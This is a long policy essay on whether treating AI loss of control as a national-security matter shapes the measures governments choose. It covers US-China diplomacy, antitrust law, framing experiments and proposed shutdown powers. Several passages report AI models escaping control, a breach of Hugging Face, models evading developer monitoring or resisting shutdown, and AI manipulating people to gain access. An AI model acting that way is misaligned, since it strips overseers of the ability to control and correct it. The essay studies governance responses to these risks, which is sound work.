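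Amodei's warning does not rule out a slowdown, but as in Aschenbrenner's argument about a national lead, an American company that fears Chinese competitors can slow down only while it stays ahead of them. An agreement with China would remove that limit, so someone who worries about Chinese competition has a selfish reason to want one. Amodei did ask for international guardrails that month, but officials can easily pay attention only to what he said about China, and the White House was already inclined to do so.

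Outsiders also have trouble judging how much either company has slowed, because most development happens long before the public sees a model. Chinese regulators would find the slowdown at least as hard to measure as American regulators would.

### The antitrust suit

American companies face a legal problem in cooperating even with each other, let alone with China. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown," Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

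The subscribers have to show an agreement. Rivals who independently do similar things do not break the law, and in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the Supreme Court dismissed a case that rested on little more than parallel behavior. Public statements by chief executives may not be enough to show an agreement. But if the companies had actually agreed to develop AI more slowly, a good motive might not protect them. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work could endanger the public. The Court ruled against it, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

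Senators have tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is sensible because companies could use safety as a pretext to keep out competitors or raise prices. Guidance would be enough for companies to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous failure, but it would give them a weaker defense if they agreed to delay products.

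National security law may already offer AI companies a way to coordinate a slowdown despite antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and companies that follow them gain a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A president who regarded loss of control as a security threat could try to do the same for an AI slowdown, with officials watching the meetings. The security framing would then help companies cooperate, but only inside the United States.

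### Paris and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

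America's absence is hard to explain by rivalry with China, because the governments named as signers are American allies and the measures in the text fall short of what the companies had already promised the White House in September. China's absence is also puzzling, because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and, in February 2025, a broader statement at a Paris summit that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

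Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). The United States had already made clear that it opposed such plans. In February it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose role is limited to reporting on evidence. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports, and the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

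China is much more receptive to a UN role, and has asked for one since at least the Geneva talks. It has not said whether it would let independent overseers visit a laboratory in Hangzhou, and it does not have to as long as the United States refuses a UN role.

### Rivalry or shared fear?

The analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit mostly thought rivalry would keep cooperation modest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard "to take aggressive action together". The record up to December fits this view well. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to keep humans in charge of decisions that humans already make, none of which would slow either country's laboratories.

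On a more hopeful reading, fear brought Trump and Xi to the subject in the first place. A president who had called the warnings a hoax agreed within weeks to a channel that some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Models had escaped over the summer, and company leaders had just told the Security Council that humanity could lose control. There was more diplomacy in 2026 than in 2024, when we would expect less if talking about security simply closed it off.

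The timing only partly supports this. The governments agreed to a dialogue in May, before the Hugging Face breach and the slowdowns, so those events cannot explain why it began. By then American officials were worried about models' hacking skills, a fear about capabilities and who has them. Relations between the two countries were also improving more generally. At the September summit China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments agreed on more favorable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Both leaders wanted a successful meeting, so they had reason to add an easy promise about AI.

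Each reading probably explains a different part of the outcome. Fear of an accident or a cyberattack helped get AI onto the agenda, and rivalry helped keep the promises undemanding. Neither chip controls nor a spying scandal stopped the 2026 meetings, which counts against the critics' prediction that talks would be cancelled. Their prediction of a narrower agenda has held up better. In 2023 both governments endorsed a warning about AI systems that do not do what people intend, but the published terms of their bilateral agreements since then cover nuclear launches, military decisions and undefined incidents.

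But other factors could also have narrowed the agenda. The Trump administration rejects rules for American AI companies from almost any international body, including those without China, and it would probably object to a treaty on control even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China makes that position easier to defend at home. The rivalry also gives Beijing an easy way to look responsible, because Xi can call for human control of AI whenever he meets Trump without being asked to show how Chinese companies ensure it.

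## How can we tell whether the framing made the difference?

American officials talk about AI as a security matter, but they are also competing with China, hearing from companies with money at stake, and holding an export law they can use immediately. Any of these other factors could explain why Washington restricts exports more readily than it regulates laboratories. Officials may also pick a measure first and justify it afterwards. The Commerce Department cited national security both when it restricted chip sales to China and when it allowed sales of the H200 chip, so the security argument alone cannot explain why it chose differently.

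### What else could explain the choice

| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Framing | Officials who hear the security argument choose different measures from similar officials who hear another argument about the same danger |
| Rivalry with China | Measures follow China's progress, whatever words officials use |
| Commercial interest | Measures change when a powerful company's interests or influence change |
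| Existing legal powers | Officials use the same law for very different dangers, and switch when Congress gives them a new one |
| Alarming incidents | Measures come soon after an incident and address what went wrong |
| Justification afterwards | Internal papers contain the measure before they contain the argument |

Rivalry is the hardest factor to separate from framing, because security arguments about AI usually describe the rivalry. Researchers need cases where one changes without the other. Britain is a partial example, because its government put "security" in the name of its AI institute and kept funding research into loss of control, yet it competes with China in AI much less than the United States does. This suggests that officials don't adopt export controls because of the label unless they also think they are in a race. But Britain makes few of the chips that China wants, so it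 may have had less to withhold.

Companies have promoted the security argument when it suited them. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Abiri found the same framing in large AI companies' advice to the White House on its AI Action Plan. In the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, one company's chief executive warned against copying China's approach, and IBM's chief privacy officer asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) discusses both statements under the heading "AI nationalism".

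But Nvidia opposed the bills with a great deal of money, and the security argument alone did not overcome that opposition before the scandal over Jensen Huang. Still, the scandal could help the bills only because they had already been written.

There is decent evidence that officials choose policies based on the powers existing law gives them, rather than on how they frame the threat. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Officials used export controls even though the reason they gave was human rights. Better evidence would be whether officials who still talk about security begin to order tests for loss of control once Congress lets them.

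Dates can rule out some claims that an incident led to a policy. The Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, so it cannot explain the export order issued in June. It could explain why companies promised in September's Joint Commitment to monitor their models' alignment, since that promise addresses what went wrong in July and does nothing to slow China.

Official justifications are little help in identifying motive, because some reasons bring legal advantages that others don't. For example, the national security label exempted the H200 rule from Trump's limits on new regulations. Justifications can also be incomplete. Someone who read only Howard Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 would not have learned of the jailbreak that started the dispute.

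### Counting words and following decisions

Studies that code speeches, such as the one by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, can show which arguments people used, but not whether those arguments changed anyone's mind.

A researcher can learn somewhat more by checking whether the framing came before the political response. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million tweets on AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress. He sorted them by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and tested whether public attention to a theme predicted later attention in Congress. It did for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics. Schiff warns that his methods can only "nod towards causation". The same news story might prompt voters to tweet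 on Monday and their representatives to tweet on Wednesday. The study also measured what politicians tweeted, not what they enacted.

The alternative is to follow one decision step by step through drafts, emails, calendars and interviews, which political scientists call process tracing. If the security framing caused the order on Fable 5, officials must have been using it before they chose export controls. Finding that they were would prove little, since they had been talking about security for years. A memo in which an official rejects a domestic safety test because the problem belongs to the security agencies would be rare but nearly decisive evidence that the framing mattered. A memo in which a lawyer recommends export law because no other statute would work by Friday evening would suggest that the choice came from the legal powers officials already had.

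*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) combined the two approaches for early AI laws in the American states, with a survey of legislators and case studies. This is much harder for national security decisions. The government may classify the documents, and officials who remember a rushed decision have an interest in making it sound reasoned. Even a complete record wouldn't show what the Commerce secretary would have done on June 12 after hearing about the same jailbreak as a consumer safety problem.

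Experiments can get at that missing comparison, because chance decides who hears which argument.

### What the climate experiments found

Myers and colleagues (2012) tested whether security arguments would win over Americans who doubted climate change. In December 2010 they gave 1,127 people one of three news articles, each about 610 words long and with the same structure, that stressed the environment (376 readers), public health (400) or national security (351). Readers clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The researchers had divided the readers by their existing views into six groups, from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive".

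Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the security article the most anger. The security article was supposed to persuade the Dismissive and the Doubtful, who both lean conservative, but they reacted most angrily to it. The two sentences that angered them most were both about national security, including one about how the Pentagon's latest planning review considered warming a key issue. Myers and colleagues suggest that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to sell them a claim they rejected.

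The experiment measured clicks on sentences, so it does not show that security arguments reduce support for climate policy. Anger is also ambiguous, because the Alarmed too were angriest at the security article, presumably because of the danger it described. The readers got the argument from a news article, whereas in Washington it came from retired generals, who had more standing with conservatives.

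Later research has not settled the matter. *Speaking through security or health* (2021), which reports an online experiment with 1,115 people, describes the evidence for the security framing as much more mixed than that for the health framing. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* calls the results so far inconsistent and attributes this to a vague definition of "national security", which can mean instability abroad, threats close to home or secure energy supplies. The paper tests each meaning separately. An AI experiment would have the same problem, since the phrase can refer to a Chinese army with better models or to an American model that nobody can shut down.

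Short messages seem to have small effects, whatever their framing. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, and no message increased donations to environmental causes.

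### Messages about AI

Few experiments have varied the argument about AI and then measured support for a policy. The closest to this question is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. All participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a security official's argument that America must stay ahead. Others read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and still others read a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Everyone was then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

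Only the Musk version had a clear effect, which GovAI reports as a 27 percent drop in agreement with military investment. The nationalist message had no clear effect, but even the people who got no further message had just read about an arms race, which is part of the same argument. The contrast between Musk and Hawking is hard to interpret because both the speaker and the message differed. The more useful result for the debate about crowding out is the near-zero correlation (−0.05) between answers to the two policy questions. Many people saw no conflict between arming against China and cooperating with it.

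More recent work mostly lacks either random assignment or a measure of support for policy. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans about the pace of AI development, raised the prospect of Chinese leadership, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while half still preferred limits. The China argument may have caused the rise, but the same people answered twice and could easily guess which answer the pollster wanted. Cheng (2026) did use random assignment, and found that warnings of a technological threat to the nation made people feel less warmly toward a foreign AI system, but that doesn't show that the warnings would increase support for policies such as export controls.

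Two studies posted on the LessWrong forum came closer to the subject of treaties. *mikko's shortform* describes two exercises, tried on 39 and 40 Americans. In one, participants played a president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but samples that small would miss anything except a very large effect. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, people who read a similar scenario thought some agreements more likely. They put the chance of a US–China deal against AI-made biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, compared with 39 percent for people who had not read it. These are forecasts, and someone can expect a treaty without wanting one. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent authorized the attack.

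The evidence on loss-of-control messages is a little better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. According to DIZH, a digital research program in Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and found no sign that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms, as many worry it does.

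A real incident may persuade people whom a general warning does not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the breach story may not explain the whole effect.

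In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included stronger chip export controls, government testing and compulsory incident reports. The new story therefore seems to have changed how dangerous people thought AI was, but there is no evidence that it changed which measures they preferred.

Opinion polls also give little sign that voters see the remedies as competing. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that 72 percent of Republicans supported export controls on AI and 72 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release. Among all voters, 59 percent supported "national-security testing" and 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing. This gap does not show that the security label reduces support, because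 the questions described different policies and the poll did not randomly assign the wording.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a better way to measure what people want. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented AI rules and had them choose one from each pair, which forced them to weigh one feature against another. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents preferred safety rules to innovation rules by 12 points, about four times the gap on either other feature. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. But the experiment did not vary the arguments for the policies, so it cannot show whether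 talk of China would have changed the answers.

### Testing legislators

The people who write export rules may respond differently from voters. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment that Schiff and Schiff ran with an AI think tank in late 2021. They sent each of about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails emphasized economics and competition with China, and others emphasized ethical problems such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. A story of either kind increased engagement by about 30 percent over an email that only introduced the think tank. The competition story did no better than the ethical one among legislators of either party. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment measured attention rather than what legislators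 wanted to do.

As a next step, researchers could give legislators and their staff the same AI bill with one of three explanatory memos. The memos would differ only in their argument. Each would describe the Hugging Face breach in the same words and mention that China has models nearly as capable as America's.

| Memo | Argument |
|---|---|
| National security | A runaway AI system could cripple the United States and leave it exposed to its adversaries |
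| Humanity | A runaway AI system could threaten people everywhere, whichever country built it |
| Public safety | AI can fail dangerously, as aircraft and medicines can, and careful rules make failure less likely |

The bill would declare loss of control a federal concern and set aside a fixed budget, but leave its main section blank. Participants would divide the budget among export controls on chips and model weights, compulsory testing before release, incident reporting, and negotiations with China on limits both sides could check. They would then pick one of the four to fill the blank section. If the critics are right, people who read the national security memo should choose export controls more often, and testing or negotiation less often, than people who read the other two.

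The study could also test whether existing law explains the choice of policy. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that an agency already has the power to order safety tests. If reading this moved more participants toward testing than any change of memo did, the law would look more important than the framing.

The main difficulty is finding enough participants. Suppose that about half of one group choose export controls, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs about 3.92/*d*² people. To detect a difference of four percentage points, the largest effect in the climate megastudy, the three groups would need 7,350 people, roughly the number of state legislators in the country. Jacobson and colleagues got answers from 129 state legislators, enough to detect a difference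 of about 30 points. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites an earlier survey of local officials that had 690 respondents, enough to detect a difference of about 13 points.

So a realistic study could detect a large effect or show that one is unlikely, but it would probably miss a small one. Researchers could look for smaller effects by running the same experiment on several thousand members of the public, as long as they did not assume that legislators think like voters. Congressional staff would be the most relevant participants, since state legislators have no power over exports. But Congress has only 535 offices, and if a fifth of them took part, the study could detect only differences of more than 30 points.

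Participants may also answer carelessly when nothing depends on their choice. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) avoided this by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending proposals. An AI study could offer each office real draft language for any one of the four measures and record which draft the office requests.

A memo experiment would not test Bigo's route to securitization, which runs through the daily work of agencies. Reading one page about national security does not put a problem in the hands of an agency that has a licensing office and a habit of classifying documents. If the security label works mainly by determining which agency gets the problem, the framing could matter a great deal even if the memos made no difference. Testing that would mean following AI bills through Congress from January 2027 and recording which committee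 and agency took charge of each one before anyone settled on a policy measure.

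## Can the danger be taken seriously without the costs of security politics?

Nobody is likely to find out soon whether the word "security" changes which AI measures governments choose, so people who want action on loss of control have to decide how to argue for it without knowing. They could ask for ordinary regulation, appeal to the survival of humanity, accept the national security label and try to limit the powers that come with it, or urge governments to prepare for an emergency. They can combine these arguments, but in a short meeting with a minister they have to lead with one.

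### Ordinary risk regulation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to manage AI as a risk and eventually to treat it as a normal subject of politics. Some of its dangers can't be eliminated, they argue, so governments need arrangements that can last for decades. Emergencies take money from other priorities, and a constant sense of crisis helps states justify surveillance. They also think that describing AI as a risk makes international agreements easier, because a government can admit that a danger is serious without accusing another government of causing it.

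The best evidence for this strategy is the EU's code, which was written without an emergency declaration and tells companies to stop work on a model if they find its risk unacceptable.

Its main weakness is that it is slow. Companies released several generations of models while the EU was turning its proposal into enforceable rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that regulators would have to keep up with the technology and that rival states would have to trust each other, but they do not explain where that trust would come from. They also warn that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal. An AI company that sends California a risk summary every three months could easily come to think of the paperwork as the safety measure.

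### The security of humanity

In a 2020 article, Nathan Sears proposed "existential security", a framework in which governments would protect humankind as a whole. This framework fits a strict loss of control better than national security does, because a system that nobody could stop would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's rivals. The best evidence that such an appeal can find support across borders comes from autumn 2026, when the heads of American companies and a Chinese Communist Party journal warned of much the same danger within two months of each other.

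Those warnings produced no limits on AI development. This strategy's main weakness is still that no institution can act for humanity as long as the United States and China can each block the Security Council. Lewis-Jones suggests that the great powers restore "common security", the Cold War idea that rivals can be safe only together. This would remove the obstacle, but the great powers would have to repair their relations first, and that is most of the difficulty.

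Hobson and Corry doubt that the idea of security extends so easily to the whole planet. The idea took its modern form in the national security institutions of the 1940s and the Cold War, and they fear that it would still divide "us" from "them". They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as a sign that security for humanity could lead to worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. Limits on AI could be much less intrusive as long as dangerous models need large data centers, because inspectors could watch the data centers instead of the public.

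### National security with limits

After the Fable 5 shutdown, some writers accepted that the US government would sometimes need to take a model off the market, and proposed rules for doing so. The argument for this strategy is that national governments already have the power to act. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who accept national measures as a first step, add that states share an interest in keeping a monopoly on force within their borders, and that AI that is hard to control threatens this monopoly everywhere.

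The Atlantic Council made the most detailed proposals. It wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model, and Congress to write them into law. The criteria would specify which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Before suspending public access to a model, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after thirty days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

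The Atlantic Council would also separate testing from enforcement. CAISI would test the models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency would supply information about threats. These arrangements would not be unusual, since American law already requires written findings and notice to Congress for sanctions and some foreign investment decisions.

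In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) proposes adding several steps before a shutdown. Officials would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and go further only if the fix failed. Even then, they could start by restricting the dangerous behavior or limiting the most capable models to approved users. Mythos 5 returned on similar terms, which Maldonado takes as proof that the government had narrower options.

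| Proposed limit | Likely effect on the June order | Difficulty with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Anthropic would have known how serious a jailbreak had to be | The criteria must cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do |
| Written finding | Anthropic could have contested it | By the time harm is "ongoing", it may be irreversible |
| Notice to Congress | Committees would have had the evidence by June 14 | None in particular |
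| Thirty-day expiry | Little, since officials lifted the controls after 18 days | The danger may continue without producing new evidence |
| Separate testing and enforcement | CAISI would have had to confirm the danger first | Export law leaves a company's American staff free to run the model |

The requirement of ongoing harm is the one least suited to loss of control. A model that had started to evade its developer's monitoring might not have hurt anyone yet, but that would be the best time to stop it. Congress could allow a second kind of finding, based on good evidence that a model has escaped its limits or resists shutdown. Maldonado also wants officials to show that a dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. This makes sense for misuse, since banning one of ten equally good hacking tools achieves little. But if ten models all tend to break out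 of their tests, that is a reason to restrict all ten.

A House bill comes closer to the problem. Introduced by members of both parties on July 23, 2026, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, so security language does not always lead officials to look abroad, at least when an American model has just caused the trouble. But "capable" is a loose standard that officials might apply to almost any leading model, so this power would need limits like the Atlantic Council's even more than export law does.

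This strategy's main weakness is that it depends on the restraint of the people whose powers it limits. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress he expected public, industry-wide rules for reviewing models, according to MLex. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate as Anthropic had, S&P Global reported. The administration still had not published its framework on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

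CAISI would also need strengthening, since according to the Atlantic Council it had too little money and no confirmed director. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to restrictions, so it recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what they volunteer. This is hard to do for loss of control, because most early evidence of it comes from inside the companies. A legal duty to report failures would help more. For open-weight models, which a shutdown order cannot reach, Maldonado proposes that any required testing take place before release.

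### Planning for the emergency

Planners can take the danger seriously without agreeing on who the enemy is. Stix and colleagues think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because companies and governments have strong reasons to give capable AI systems more and more access. They expect that a system will at some point have, or be able to get, everything it needs to cause a disaster, which they call a "state of vulnerability". After that, a misaligned aim or a simple malfunction could set off the disaster, so solving alignment would not be enough. They do not estimate the probability of any particular scenario, and their argument assumes that the pressure to give AI more access will continue, although a few bad accidents might reverse it.

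They start with three things people can control without fully understanding a model. The first is its deployment context, meaning what the system is for, where it runs, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The second is its "affordances", or means of affecting the world, such as a network connection, and the third is its permissions to use them. For example, a system that manages a hospital's network might need access to administrators' accounts, but the hospital could require a person to approve any attempt to lock one.

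The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence for this strategy, because the company contained the intrusion on its own. It also shows the strategy's main weakness, because OpenAI's limits on its models' access failed. Stix and colleagues themselves expect that future systems may manipulate people into giving them more access. Limits on access may therefore be least effective for the systems where they matter most. No emergency plan helps after a strict loss of control.

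Governments could also adopt a plan as an easy substitute for regulating companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), whose recommendations include preparing for cyberattacks and epidemics, says that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

### Floyd's tests

Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization, which draws on the just war tradition, addresses when governments may go beyond normal rules. Floyd's *Symposium introduction* lists five tests that anyone who wants to start emergency measures must pass.

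There must be a real threat to the survival or essential character of something, with "a sufficiently high probability". *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a later book chapter by Floyd, explains that people should judge this by the evidence available at the time. The threat need not come from an enemy, since Floyd includes harm that people cause through neglect, which fits a company that loses control of its model. Loss of control in the strict sense meets this condition if it is likely enough. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably does not, based on what is publicly known, because a disputed flaw in one product's safeguards is far from being a threat to the country's survival.

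The thing to be protected must also deserve protection. Human beings qualify automatically, while a state qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. In a footnote to *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), Floyd adds that only democracies can qualify. This condition favors Sears's approach, because an appeal to humanity covers people in China whatever anyone thinks of their government.

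U.S. officials would have more trouble with Floyd's next two tests. One requires them to sincerely intend to remove the threat they name, so they may not use runaway AI as an excuse to hold back China or punish a company. The other requires the expected good to outweigh the expected harm, counting only protection from that threat as good. A bigger lead over China therefore cannot help justify an emergency order about loss of control unless the lead makes loss of control less likely, as Aschenbrenner claims.

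Finally, emergency measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful options, though that chance can still be low. Export controls do badly on this test because they let a dangerous model keep running at home. An order to shut down a model that had already escaped would do much better. For most of the work, such as testing models and limiting their permissions, ordinary regulation looks at least as promising and does less harm.

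Passing all five tests permits a government to take emergency measures. Floyd thinks it has a duty to take them only if it has tried ordinary measures and they have failed, or if the evidence already shows that ordinary measures would not work, as when missiles are on the way. The US government has not yet tried a federal law requiring safety tests, so on this view it should normally start there. But nobody can wait to see whether regulation fails to stop a strict loss of control, so the evidence would have to come from smaller failures, like the one in July.

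Floyd also requires emergency measures to end once the threat is gone. Stix and colleagues think people would have to keep a state of vulnerability in check permanently. If they are right, the emergency might never end, so emergency powers would be acceptable only until regular institutions could take over.

The criminologist Ian Loader objects that frightened officials will not stop to consult a list of principles and may deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that two weeks passed between Britain's first advice to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and its legal lockdown, which left time to think. The Fable 5 order came much faster, and officials called it an export control. This is a good reason to write the principles into law beforehand, as the Atlantic Council proposes, so that officials don't have to work them out in a hurry.

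### How likely does the danger have to be?

In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) argues that Floyd does not account for how hard it is to judge whether a threat is real. Loss of control over AI is especially hard to judge. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent within 30 years without strong regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

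Floyd's test of proportionality is roughly *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability that a measure removes, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the harm the measure does. If *L* is about 8 billion lives and *p* is 5 percent, a measure that removes a hundredth of that probability saves 4 million lives on average. If *p* is only 0.01 percent, it still saves 8,000. This test alone could justify harsh measures against very unlikely disasters. Floyd prevents that by also requiring a "sufficiently high" probability, but gives no number, so people who disagree about *p* can apply the same theory and reach opposite answers.

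The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of where AI is heading, and each suggests a different answer to Floyd's first test.

| View of AI | Is loss of control a real existential threat? | Strategy it favors |
|---|---|---|
| "Mirage": mostly hype | No | Ordinary law against fraud and careless use |
| "Normal technology": powerful but manageable | Probably not, though serious accidents are possible | Risk regulation and preparedness |
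| "Autonomous power": may escape human control | Yes | Emergency powers with limits, and a treaty |

Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks from AI "speculative". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the threat is real but recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent problems. That advice rests partly on the claim that AI companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten people, which is harder to believe after the summer of 2026.

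A high estimate of the danger does not automatically favor emergency powers. Hinton's 10 percent assumes weak regulation, so someone who accepts it could reasonably put ordinary regulation first. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would find an American shutdown power far too little, because another country could still build the system. The effect of a measure, *r*, can also be negative, for example if a crackdown moves AI research into secret military laboratories. So two people who both put the danger at 5 percent may disagree about emergency powers because they expect governments to use them differently.

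The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would change people's minds and whether it would arrive in time to change course. Compulsory incident reports do well by this standard. They cost little, so people who put the danger at a tenth of a percent and people who put it at 10 percent can both support them, and both would get better evidence about how often AI systems escape control.
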